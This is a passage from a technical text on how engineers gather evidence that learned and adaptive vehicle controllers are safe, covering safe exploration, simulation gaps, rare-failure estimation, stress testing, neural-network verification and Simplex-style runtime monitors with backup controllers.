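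A confidence band is the estimate plus or minus some multiple of this standard deviation. For 99 percent confidence at one chosen speed, the multiple is about 2.6. A controller that relies on the band needs it to hold at every speed and after every new measurement. For this, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use the multiple

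B + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(m/δ))

Here *K* is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, *I* the identity matrix, *σ* the noise level, *m* the number of unknown functions, and *δ* the permitted probability that the true value ever leaves the band. The constant *B* is an upper limit on the unknown function's size, measured by a norm that is larger for functions that vary rapidly. In the hull example, *B* = 3 implies that the force never exceeds 3 newtons.

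With that value and a single measurement, the multiple is 6.7 for a *δ* of 1 percent and 9.8 for a *δ* of one in a billion. The extra reliability seems to require very little compared with the billions of test hours that Butler and Finelli calculated, because the formula treats *B*, the kernel and the noise limit as certain. An engineer who is only 99 percent sure of *B* cannot use the band to support a claim of one failure in a billion, whatever the value of *δ*.

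### Safe exploration

In safe exploration, a controller starts in a region already known to be safe and enlarges it only where the whole band stays inside the limits. Suppose the vehicle's first measurement shows a sideways force of zero, the force must not exceed 2 newtons, and *δ* is 1 percent. With the numbers above and a length scale of 1, the controller may go about 0.3 metres per second faster. It then measures again at the new speed, recalculates the band, and speeds up further only if the whole band stays inside the limits at the higher speed. If the length scale were wrongly set to 2, the controller could take a first step twice as long.

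This procedure assumes that the vehicle can reach any condition that needs to be measured. When the unknown function is the vehicle's own dynamics, the controller cannot predict with certainty where a command will take the vehicle. Many earlier methods also return the system to a fixed starting state after every trial, which is rarely possible in flight. Prajapat and colleagues avoid both requirements. Their controller keeps the set of all models that fit inside the band and searches for a plan that respects every limit under all of these models and ends in the safe region. The plan must also lead, under at least one of the models, to a state where the band is still wide.

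The vehicle then carries out the plan. If it follows the predicted path, it takes a measurement in the uncertain state. If it strays far from that path, it must have passed through another state where the model was inaccurate, and the measurements there are also informative. The process ends when no safe plan leads to an uncertain state.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the vehicle never violates a limit and the process ends after a finite number of rounds. By then the controller has learned enough to use every safe policy connected to its starting point, apart from those too close to a limit. It cannot learn to use a safe policy reachable only through unsafe ones. For example, a craft that is safe at low and high speeds but vibrates dangerously in between would never learn to use the high speeds.

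A second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as its task requires. It compares the best performance any plausible model allows with the performance it can already guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a six-dimensional drone model tracking a heart-shaped path and on a four-dimensional racing-car model, with ten random seeds each. Its accumulated tracking error, relative to a controller with an exact model of the dynamics, was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that learned nothing during the run and one that explored first and then performed the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds. These results suggest that the algorithm is practical to run, but they do not test the theorem's assumptions on a real vehicle.

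The amount of data needed depends heavily on how the plant behaves. Let *L* be the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one time step with the controller running. A prediction error of up to 1 millimetre per step adds up, after *h* steps, to at most 1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*h*−1) millimetres. After 50 steps, this bound is about 1 centimetre for *L* = 0.9, but 1.16 metres for *L* = 1.1. A controller that must stay safe in the worst case can therefore explore an unstable plant only in very short or very cautious steps, unless a feedback loop has already stabilised the plant.

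Prajapat and colleagues also derive lower limits on the number of samples that any algorithm needs. With the squared-exponential kernel, halving the tolerated error multiplies this number by about four, apart from a logarithmic factor, as in the thruster example. With a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, the factor is about 21 when the state has six dimensions and the kernel's smoothness parameter is 2.5.

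### When the assumptions are wrong

The safety theorem requires a known value of *B*, the right kernel, a firm limit on the noise, limits on how steeply the dynamics can change, and a safe region to start from. In that region, a known controller must keep the vehicle safe under every model in the initial band. Prajapat and colleagues suggest constructing the region with a Lyapunov function that works for many sampled models, so safe exploration still starts from a stability argument.

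The dynamics stop being smooth when a wing stalls, a propeller starts to cavitate or a vehicle touches the seabed. A controller that has measured only the smooth behaviour below a stall will produce a narrow band that extends past it. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are fixed and old measurements stay valid, which is a serious restriction for an adaptive controller. If ice builds up on a wing, measurements taken before the ice formed keep the band narrow around a function that no longer describes the aircraft.

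If *B* is too small, the band is too narrow everywhere. No finite set of measurements can establish *B*, since a function may have a sharp spike between any two of them. *B* therefore has to come from physics or experience with similar vehicles.

Engineers can test an uncertainty band by predicting new measurements and counting how many fall outside it. If all 20 measurements in a test fall inside, the formula for failure-free trials gives 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 14 percent of similar measurements would fall outside. The test measurements are also not a fair sample of the conditions that matter, because the controller takes them where it already predicts it will be safe.

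Larger values for *B* and the noise limit make the band more trustworthy but also wider, and the controller may then be unable to leave its starting region. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed noise limit may be conservative and suggest replacing it with a probabilistic description, which would weaken the safety guarantee. The noise limit also determines the smallest tolerance the algorithm can achieve.

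### Evidence before an irreversible action

Even with correct assumptions, a careful controller may be unable to learn what it needs. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies what happens when measurements use up a safety margin. Saligrama uses the term "commitment" for the first action after which there is no safe way to continue if one of the models still under consideration is correct. A vehicle exploring under ice commits when it passes the point from which a weakened battery could no longer bring it back. The vehicle needs evidence that the battery is healthy before that point, because later measurements cannot justify the decision to go on.

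In the main example, a controller operates a device that heats up. A command *u* produces useful output *u* but uses up *θu*² of a thermal reserve *d*₀. The value of *θ* is zero for a healthy device and a known positive number for a worn one. After each command, the controller observes *θu* plus noise of standard deviation *σ*. Saligrama measures the evidence for whether the device is healthy or worn by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two explanations. Each command contributes *θ*²*u*²/(2*σ*²).

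A controller that must not overheat a worn device can let the sum of u² reach at most d₀/θ before it commits. The total evidence it can gather by then is therefore no more than

θ²/(2σ²) · d₀/θ = θd₀/(2σ²)

The available evidence given by this expression does not depend on the length of the mission, so waiting does not help, but the required evidence grows with mission length. If the controller must operate for *T* rounds with an accident probability of at most 1/T², it needs about 2 ln *T* units of evidence, or about 14 units for 1,000 rounds. If *θ*, *d*₀ and *σ* all equal 1, only half a unit is available. By Saligrama's bound, every controller that is safe in both cases then gives up at least about 30 percent of the extra output that would be possible if the device were known to be healthy.

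Saligrama also sketches an aeroelastic version, in which the controller observes a noisy signal of flutter, a self-sustaining vibration of a wing. The signal grows with the square of the command, and fatigue damage grows with the command's fourth power. Evidence and damage then both depend on the sum of the commands' fourth powers, so making more but gentler manoeuvres produces no more evidence for the same damage. A separate sensor that measures the remaining margin directly can remove this difficulty, so a strain gauge or temperature probe may improve safety more than a better learning algorithm.

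A few measurements may be enough to narrow down which component is faulty. Suppose one of eight thrusters is overheating and the controller has time for two sensor readings, each on one thruster, before the faulty one reaches its limit. If the signal is as large as the standard deviation of the noise, Saligrama's bound shows that no method can always narrow the list of possible faulty thrusters to fewer than three and still include the faulty one with 99 percent reliability. The controller could protect every thruster on the list by reducing its power, and would lose less thrust than if it reduced power on all eight.

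Much better guarantees are possible when a safe experiment can be repeated without using anything up. In Saligrama's braking example, a vehicle approaches a wall from a fixed distance, brakes fully, measures its deceleration and returns to the start. With 10 metres to stop and a worst-case deceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, it can start at 2 metres per second. If the true deceleration is 0.5, the highest safe speed is about 3.2. The controller raises the speed in line with the lower end of its confidence interval for the deceleration, and the average shortfall per trial approaches zero. The proof requires every trial to end in a state from which the next can safely begin. It also requires braking ability to stay constant, a condition that fails if a thruster gathers weed between trials.

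### Collecting data from an unstable plant

To design a controller for an unstable plant, engineers need data from the condition they want to study, but without a controller the plant soon moves away from that condition. Werner and Peherstorfer (2025), in *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference*, solve this problem by stabilising a few directions of motion at a time.

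Their algorithm begins with random inputs around the desired steady state. From the first samples it infers a controller for the directions in which the plant has already moved, then uses that controller to choose the next input. The next sample may reveal a new direction, which the algorithm adds to the controller. It stops when the state settles near the desired value or no new directions appear. Inputs from each successive controller tend to keep the plant near the steady state, where a linear approximation holds.

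Stabilising a plant can take fewer samples than identifying it because it requires less information. Suppose the next state is *ax* + *bu* and the controller always applies *u* = −0.5*x*. The data then determine only *a* − 0.5*b*. A plant with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1 produces the same data as one with *a* = 1.7 and *b* = 2, since the state is multiplied by 0.7 at each step in both cases. An engineer cannot tell from these data which plant is being controlled, but knows that the controller stabilises both.

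For a plant with *n* independent directions of motion and *p* inputs, Werner and Peherstorfer prove that *n* + *p* samples are enough if each sample adds new information and the state stays close to the steady state. Under stricter conditions, *n* samples are enough. An aircraft's pitching motion, with four state variables and one elevator, would need five samples or perhaps four. In numerical experiments, which included a power network and the flow behind an obstacle, the method needed up to ten times fewer samples than unguided data collection.

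The thruster example required up to 100 trials for a single number because its readings were noisy. Werner and Peherstorfer assume that each sample is an exact evaluation of the plant's equations, so their sample counts do not apply directly to a real sensor. Their theorem requires the state to remain "close enough" to the steady state but gives no distance that an assessor could check. If the data do not yield a stabilising controller, the algorithm collects new samples at states it selects, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible with an aircraft in flight. The algorithm also starts by applying random inputs, before any controller exists to correct them. The method is therefore better suited to designing a controller from a computationally demanding simulation than to learning on an unprotected vehicle.

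### Learned features and a few adjustable coefficients

Another way to reduce the number of measurements is to do most of the learning before the mission. Let *x* be the vehicle's state and *w* the current conditions, such as wind or payload. The designer approximates the unknown force as

f(x,w) ≈ φ(x)a(w)

The features *φ* describe the shapes that the force can take, and the coefficients *a* set how much each shape contributes. For example, the drag on an underwater vehicle is roughly the sum of a term proportional to speed and one proportional to speed squared. A new payload changes the coefficients of these terms, so the vehicle has to estimate only two numbers. If engineers can't specify the right shapes by hand, a neural network can learn them from earlier data.

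O'Connell, Shi and colleagues made this approach well known in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022). They trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flight data from several wind conditions. They also trained a second network to identify the wind condition from the features, and penalised features that made this identification possible. Information specific to each wind condition therefore had to go into the coefficients. In flight, the first network stayed fixed while an adaptive law updated the coefficients using both the tracking error and the error in the predicted force.

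The drone then flew in a wind tunnel at wind speeds of up to 12.1 metres per second, including winds stronger than any in the training data. According to Caltech, its tracking error was about 2.5 to 4 times smaller than that of comparable adaptive controllers without a deep network. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because it comes from a physical drone flying in real wind. O'Connell and colleagues also proved that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a bound that depends on the sensor noise, how fast the wind changes and how well the features can represent the force.

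The split also helps an assessor. Because the network is frozen, engineers can examine it before flight. They can also confine the coefficients to a fixed range with the projection method used in classical adaptive control. If there are three coefficients, a simulator can test every combination of ten values of each in 1,000 runs. Engineers cannot test a controller this way if it keeps changing thousands of network weights.

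The conflict between information and risk remains, however. In a steady hover the features hardly change, so the coefficients can drift as they do in classical adaptive control. If the features cannot represent a condition, such as a broken propeller or ice on the rotor blades, no coefficients will fit it. The 12 minutes of data are enough only if later conditions combine shapes from the training flights.

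In *MAGIC-VFM*, Lupu and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to ground vehicles, using a network that also receives camera images of the terrain. They tested it outdoors on slopes, with slippage and weakened actuators. The images give the controller information about terrain changes that it would otherwise have to infer from the vehicle's motion, but the guarantee still depends on how well the trained network represents the terrain.

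### A tracker for an underwater vehicle with an arm

*Hierarchical Topology-Aware Planning and Control of Underwater Vehicle-Manipulator Systems in Confined Environments* (Abdelwahab, Carli and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller learned from only six trials using Gaussian processes. The vehicle was a small BlueROV-class robot, a type that can carry a mechanical arm through caves and pipes. In each round, the algorithm fitted a model of how commands change the vehicle's velocity, improved a neural-network policy on simulated runs of that model, and tried the new policy on the vehicle. It did not restrict these trials to actions that a confidence band showed to be safe.

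All the tests took place in the Gazebo simulator. On the training path, the root-mean-square position error fell from 0.329 metres with a simple feedback controller to 0.065 metres with the learned policy after six trials. On 40 new paths, it fell from 0.334 to 0.066 metres. The learned policy had a smaller position error on all 40 paths, but a smaller heading error on only 30. Both controllers used about the same thrust on most types of path, so more thrust alone does not explain the improvement.

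The first learned policy, however, strayed up to 1.045 metres from the training path, compared with 0.378 metres for the simple controller. It had been optimised on a model built from too little data. The narrowest passages in the separate route-planning tests were less than 0.8 metres wide, so an error as large as the policy's in a real passage that narrow could have destroyed the vehicle before the second trial.

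Even the final policy may not be accurate enough for the planned routes. Its largest error on each new path averaged 0.141 metres, whereas the planned routes' minimum clearance from obstacles had a median of 0.100 metres. The two figures come from different sets of paths, and a vehicle may not make its largest error at the narrowest point or towards an obstacle. But they show why a low average error cannot establish that a passage is safe.

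Abdelwahab and colleagues describe their results as "empirical tracking evidence rather than a formal safety guarantee". The learned policy has no direct rule for avoiding obstacles. They recommend combining it with a safety filter, a separate component that overrides dangerous commands. They leave tests on a physical vehicle to future work.

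## Simulation and the search for failures

The first policy that Abdelwahab and colleagues trained strayed a metre off course, but it did no damage because the vehicle was simulated. A simulator is a program that calculates how a plant would move and what its sensors would measure. Engineers can run thousands of simulated dives overnight, including any number that end in a crash. This removes the shortage of trials, but the results depend on how closely the simulated vehicle resembles the real one. The simulation gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the real vehicle.

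### The test ladder

Engineers usually put a controller through a series of increasingly realistic and expensive tests before trying it on the real vehicle. The first is desktop simulation, in which one program contains both the controller and the equations that model the vehicle. It can cover thousands of flight conditions and quickly reveals a wrong sign or a badly chosen gain. However, the simulation usually pauses the aircraft while the controller computes, so a controller that is too slow for real flight can still pass.

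A hardware-in-the-loop test can catch this problem. The actual flight computer runs the controller and exchanges signals in real time with a simulated aircraft, so the test includes processing time, communication delays and wiring errors. The hovering vehicle with an adaptation gain of 100, for example, would pass a desktop simulation without delays but fail this test.

Wind tunnels and towing tanks let engineers measure forces instead of calculating them, usually on a scale model of the vehicle. The flow around the model matches the flow around the full-size vehicle only if both have the same Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity. A tenth-scale model of an underwater vehicle that travels at 2 metres per second would have to move at 20 metres per second in the same water. A tenth-scale airliner model in ordinary air would have to exceed the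 speed of sound, which would change the flow. A small underwater robot can be tested in a tank at full size, but the tank's walls can affect the flow, and the tank lacks ocean currents.

Only the vehicle itself combines a flexible structure, worn actuators, real sensor noise and real weather. Because trials on it are so few, engineers use simulations and ground tests to decide what to try. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe this process for a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. The controller learned from scratch in each trial. Desktop simulations and hardware-in-the-loop tests showed how long a trial had to be for learning to converge, and the ground tests also showed how much data the flight computer could process at each update. The available airspace limited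 how long a trial could last.

Five of the 21 flight trials still failed to meet their specification. According to the notes on two trials, the phase for learning the aircraft's dynamics was too short, although the engineers had estimated on the ground how long learning would take.

### Training on many simulated vehicles

Engineers can also use a simulator to train the controller. In reinforcement learning, a computer places the simulated vehicle in a starting state, lets a neural network choose the commands, and scores the result, for instance by penalising distance from the desired path. It then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring commands more likely, and repeats the process, often for millions of steps. Engineers can freeze the weights before loading the network onto the real vehicle.

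Training a controller in simulation favours behaviour that scores well in the simulator, even if it works only because the simulator is wrong. Domain randomisation reduces this problem by drawing new values for the simulated vehicle's mass, drag, thrust, sensor noise and delays on each run, so the controller has to perform acceptably across all these variations.

Suppose an underwater vehicle corrects its depth in steps. The controller orders a correction of *k* times the depth error, and the vehicle moves by *b* times what the controller ordered. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − *bk*. If the simulator always uses *b* = 1, training will find *k* = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. If *b* instead varies evenly between 0.5 and 2, the value that minimises the average squared error after one step is

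k = (average of b)/(average of b²) = 1.25/1.75 ≈ 0.71

| True value of b | Error factor per step, trained at b = 1 | Error factor per step, trained on b from 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| 3 | −2.00 | −1.14 |

A negative factor means that the vehicle overshoots. With *b* = 2, the controller trained on a single model oscillates forever, while the one trained with domain randomisation settles. However, domain randomisation makes the controller slower when *b* is 0.5 or 1, and it does not prevent instability at *b* = 3, which is well outside the training range.

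A network with memory can avoid some of this performance loss by estimating *b* from recent movements. Its behaviour adapts even though its weights are frozen, so an assessor has to examine how it responds to sequences of measurements as well as to single ones.

Randomisation also covers only the effects in the simulator's equations, which is a particular problem under water. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* that motion along one axis can cause forces along others, and that a vehicle must accelerate some of the surrounding water. If the equations leave out a coupling between forward speed and pitch, no choice of drag coefficient will reproduce it. Xu and colleagues consider policies trained purely in simulation only weakly suited to real vehicles unless training explicitly includes uncertainty and physical limits.

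### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

Once the weights are frozen, engineers can estimate a controller's failure probability by running the simulator many times. If each run fails with probability *p*, then *N* independent runs estimate *p* with a relative error of about

1/√(pN)

A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 failures. If *p* is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. At one second per run, this would take one processor more than three years, or 1,000 processors about 28 hours. If *p* is one in a billion, the 1,000 processors would need more than three years.

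Most of these runs simulate harmless conditions. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then corrects the result. Suppose a drone crashes whenever a sideways gust exceeds 4.75, on a scale where gusts have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This happens about once in a million flights. The engineer instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so about half the simulated flights end in a crash. Each crash then counts as the ratio of the gust's true probability density to its density in the simulation. For a gust of size *x*, this weight is

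exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

A crash in a gust of 5 has a weight of about 3.8 millionths. The sum of the weights divided by the number of runs estimates the true crash probability. With about 540 runs, the estimate has a relative error of 10 percent.

But the engineer has to know which conditions are dangerous. Suppose an equally strong gust from the other side also causes a crash, which doubles the true probability. The altered simulation will almost never produce such a gust, so the engineer would report half the true probability, with an apparent error of only 10 percent. In a realistic simulation, conditions change every second, and dangerous combinations can be much harder to guess.

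### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. The learner controls the environment, and the system under test stays fixed. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

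The search controls the simulator through the seeds of its random-number generator. A seed determines the pilots' next random manoeuvres, and the same seed always reproduces them. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator, with its sensor, aircraft and pilot models, is too complicated for the search to control every part explicitly.

At each step, the algorithm chooses a seed and adds the logarithm of the resulting manoeuvre's probability to a score, so unlikely manoeuvres lower the score. When the encounter ends, it adds a bonus if there was a near-collision. Otherwise it subtracts the smallest distance between the aircraft, which steers later attempts toward narrower misses. The algorithm records which early choices led to high scores and tries them more often, while still testing new ones. It returns the encounter with the highest score.

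Lee and colleagues found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Plain random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In several cases, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react, so the advice they then followed brought them closer together. With three aircraft, the system could send each one conflicting coordination messages. All three then received the same climb rate and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

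A second version of the method runs two systems in parallel and looks for cases in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. Engineers could use the same comparison to test an updated controller against the version it replaces.

Lee and colleagues chose starting situations that were likely to lead to conflict and then searched for failures, so the 18 percent figure is not an accident rate. A search that finds no failure also does not prove that a situation is safe. The simulation assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not reveal failures caused by sensor noise or a distracted pilot. However, engineers can use the failures it found as centres for importance sampling.

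### Proofs about a neural network

Formal verification can show that no failure exists in a stated set of inputs. Many networks use nodes called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with input *x*, two such nodes and output *y*:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and *y* must never exceed 1.5. Reachability analysis computes a set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output. A quick calculation gives each node a range from 0 to 1, so *y* ranges from 0 to 2, which does not prove the property. This range is too wide because the two nodes are never positive together. If the engineer splits the inputs at zero, one node is always zero in each half and *y* never exceeds 1, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs.

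Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that postpones splitting the problem into cases and can often avoid most of the splits. Katz and colleagues tested it on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, the variant of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which advises turns. This version replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together needed less than 3 megabytes.

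Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation where another aircraft is directly ahead. They also tried to prove a property of the score that this advice receives when the other aircraft is distant and slow. They succeeded on 41 networks in about 110 hours but ran out of time on the other four. For another property, they found an input for which a network's output did not match the original table, and they planned to retrain that network. Earlier tests of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

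A related property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers later judged this behaviour acceptable. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding errors could invalidate its proofs.

Rounding is still a difficulty. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that counterexamples very close to a limit may be classified differently depending on the details of the arithmetic. Their competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A safety assessor would prefer a proof that an independent program can check, which Katz and colleagues listed as future work.

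The 2026 competition's problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. Inclusion does not mean that any tool verified the network, and the properties checked for image classifiers are often narrow. In one group of problems, tools check whether a network's answer stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A controller's properties must hold over a much wider range of conditions. The competition's network for proving Lyapunov stability had only 275 parameters and six inputs.

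In another problem, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A second neural network replaces the camera and generates images from four numbers, which describe the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and variations in the surroundings. A proof covers only the images this generator can produce, so the simulation gap remains.

### From the network to the control loop

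*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes between verifying a network alone and verifying a control system whose specification concerns the state of the plant, because proving that a network gives sensible advice does not prove that two aircraft will not collide.

Closed-loop analysis starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state. It bounds the commands the network can issue anywhere in this box, calculates where they could take the modelled vehicle in one time step, and encloses the result in a new box. It then repeats the process from the new box. If no box contains an unsafe state, the modelled vehicle is safe for the number of steps analysed. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may be able to reach only part of the box.

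The boxes can grow even when the set of possible states does not. Suppose the plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step. Each time, the upright box needed to enclose the rotated square has sides √2 times as long as the square's, so after ten steps the sides are 32 times their original length.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that reduces this growth by dividing the boxes and the cases for network nodes where the estimated benefit is greatest. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, converted from continuous motion to discrete time steps. CORA, its closest rival, verifies both networks on their own and closed loops, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

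| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 s | Inconclusive |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved in 79 s | Proved in 13 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | Proved in 865 s | Proved in 265 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Eight of the 12 specifications appeared to be true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. None of the six tools proved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking specifications. The docking problem has only four state variables, so having few variables does not guarantee an easy proof. The successful proofs cover a model that moves in discrete steps, so applying them to a real spacecraft also requires bounding the error of each step and what can happen between steps.

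### When the weights change

A proof about a network depends on the network's weights. Suppose learning in service changes the two-node network's output to *y* = h₁ + 1.6h₂. An input of −1 now gives 1.6, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. The old proof is still correct for the original weights, but the network controlling the vehicle now has different weights.

Engineers could repeat the proof after each update, but this is more practical for occasional updates between missions than for a controller that changes at every time step, as the one on the Citation did in its continuous-learning trials. Reluplex took nearly eight hours to check one property on 42 networks, and even CLIPPER's 3.5 seconds is too long for such a controller. The 2026 competition's new specification language can describe several networks together, so an engineer could ask whether a retrained network ever differs from the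 approved one by more than a set amount.

If the network keeps learning, the engineer would have to verify every set of weights that learning could reach. This requires limiting the weights, for instance through projection, and treating them as unknown inputs in the analysis. If both output weights in the small network can take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, the output still never exceeds 1.5, because only one node is active at a time. One proof then covers all these networks. An ACAS Xu network would have about 13,000 unknown weights in addition to its five inputs. Changes can also multiply from layer to layer. If all the weights in seven successive layers increase by 10 percent, the output can nearly double, even if the constant terms stay the same.

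A frozen network with a few adjustable coefficients, such as Neural-Fly's, is much easier to verify. Its predicted force is a weighted sum of fixed features, so for any state the largest and smallest values occur at corners of the coefficients' permitted range. With three coefficients there are eight corners, and proving that the force stays within its limits at each one covers the whole range.

This shortcut does not work for the closed loop, because the coefficients change during flight and the trajectory depends on them nonlinearly. The analysis must treat each coefficient as another state variable that changes according to the update law. Three extra variables may be feasible, but 13,000 are far more than the tools in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison could handle. Researchers are also trying to build logical constraints into training, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*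 describes the resulting guarantees as probabilistic.

### Checking the simulator against the vehicle

Running more simulations reduces sampling error but not the simulation gap. Lee and colleagues quote near-collision probabilities for ACAS X from three sets of simulated encounters. The largest set, with 75 million encounters, gives 3.6 in 10,000, with a sampling error of only about 0.6 percent of that figure if all encounters count equally. The other two sets give 1.7 and 187 in 10,000. The sets contain different mixtures of encounters, so the choice of set affects the estimate far more than sampling error does.

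Probability estimates for rare failures are especially sensitive to small errors in a model. If the drone in the earlier example crashes in gusts 10 percent weaker than the simulator predicts, its crash probability is about 9.5 in a million instead of one in a million.

Engineers can measure part of the simulation gap by repeating each real trial in the simulator with the same commands and the measured wind or current. Suppose that in ten dives, an underwater vehicle needs on average 0.3 metres more to stop than the simulator predicts, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The engineers can add 0.3 metres to every prediction. But if the differences from the original predictions are normally distributed, a 95 percent prediction interval for the next difference still runs from −0.65 to 1.25 metres. Running more simulated dives would not narrow this interval.

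These pairs also reduce the number of real dives needed to estimate an average. The engineers take the average of many simulated dives and add the average real-minus-simulated difference from the ten pairs. If the real and simulated results vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.9, this estimates the real average about as precisely as 50 real dives without a simulator would. The method works even if the simulator has a consistent error, because the real dives correct for it. It is little help in estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure, since ten dives will almost certainly contain none.

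Some errors in a simulator show up only in certain trials. A simulator that overstates thrust and drag by the same factor still predicts the correct cruising speed, so runs at steady speed will seem to confirm it. But when the motor stops, the real vehicle will coast further than the simulated one. Engineers should therefore look for manoeuvres on which plausible versions of the simulator disagree. They should also record their predictions before each trial and keep some trials out of the tuning process. If they have ten dives and adjust the drag coefficient until the simulator reproduces them all, they have no independent evidence that it will predict the eleventh.

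A successful comparison applies only to similar conditions. Xu and colleagues note that models of the forces on an underwater vehicle depend strongly on its shape, its motion and the surrounding water. Engineers who attach a new sensor or move to another site must therefore repeat at least part of the comparison. Sea trials, test flights and orbital experiments can provide the measurements, but only for conditions in which operators are willing to risk the vehicle.

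## Monitors and backup controllers

Tests and proofs rarely show that a learned or adaptive controller is always safe, so engineers often try to prevent its unsafe commands from causing harm. A small, separately verified mechanism monitors the vehicle and takes over before it leaves its safe limits. If that mechanism works, the main controller can be a neural network that nobody can interpret or an adaptive law whose parameters have changed since take-off.

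### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, has four parts. A complex controller normally steers the vehicle. A backup controller, which may perform less well but is simple enough to verify, can replace it. A runtime monitor checks whether the backup could still rescue the vehicle from its present state, and a switch hands control to the backup before a rescue becomes impossible.

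The monitor only needs a description of the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe, so it does not have to check whether the complex controller's commands are sensible. A Lyapunov function for the backup never increases while the backup is in control, so engineers can calculate part of this region by finding the largest value of the function below which the vehicle stays within every limit.

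Suppose the complex controller heads for an accident once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one of every 1,000 such emergencies. The vehicle then has an accident about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers could support the 1-in-1,000 figure with about 3,000 successful rescues from emergencies they create deliberately, many of them on a test bench. Without any knowledge of the architecture, they would need about 300,000 hours of operation to demonstrate the same accident rate. To meet the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours, the monitor and backup could fail only once in 10 million emergencies. Demonstrating that would take 30 million rescues, so most of the evidence must come from analysing the monitor and backup.

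The emergencies created in tests must also resemble real ones. A thruster choked with weed may both cause an emergency and weaken the backup controller's response. The backup would then fail much more often at sea than in tests with a clean thruster.

### The ASTM practice for aircraft

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned this idea into a design practice, F3269. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active; it replaced a 2017 edition. It was written for unmanned aircraft but may also suit parts of crewed ones, with a human as either the complex controller or the backup.

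The designer sets two boundaries. The vehicle must never cross the outer one. When it reaches the inner one, the monitor hands control to the backup controller. The gap between the boundaries must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

ASTM also requires the designer to work out where the protection applies. Let *B* be the set of conditions in which at least one backup can demonstrably keep the vehicle safe, and *M* the set in which at least one monitor can demonstrably detect trouble. The vehicle is protected only in the conditions that belong to both:

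D = B ∩ M

For example, an underwater vehicle's sonar may stop detecting the seabed when the vehicle pitches by more than 30 degrees. The vehicle then has no protection against hitting the seabed at steeper angles, even if its backup controller works at any angle.

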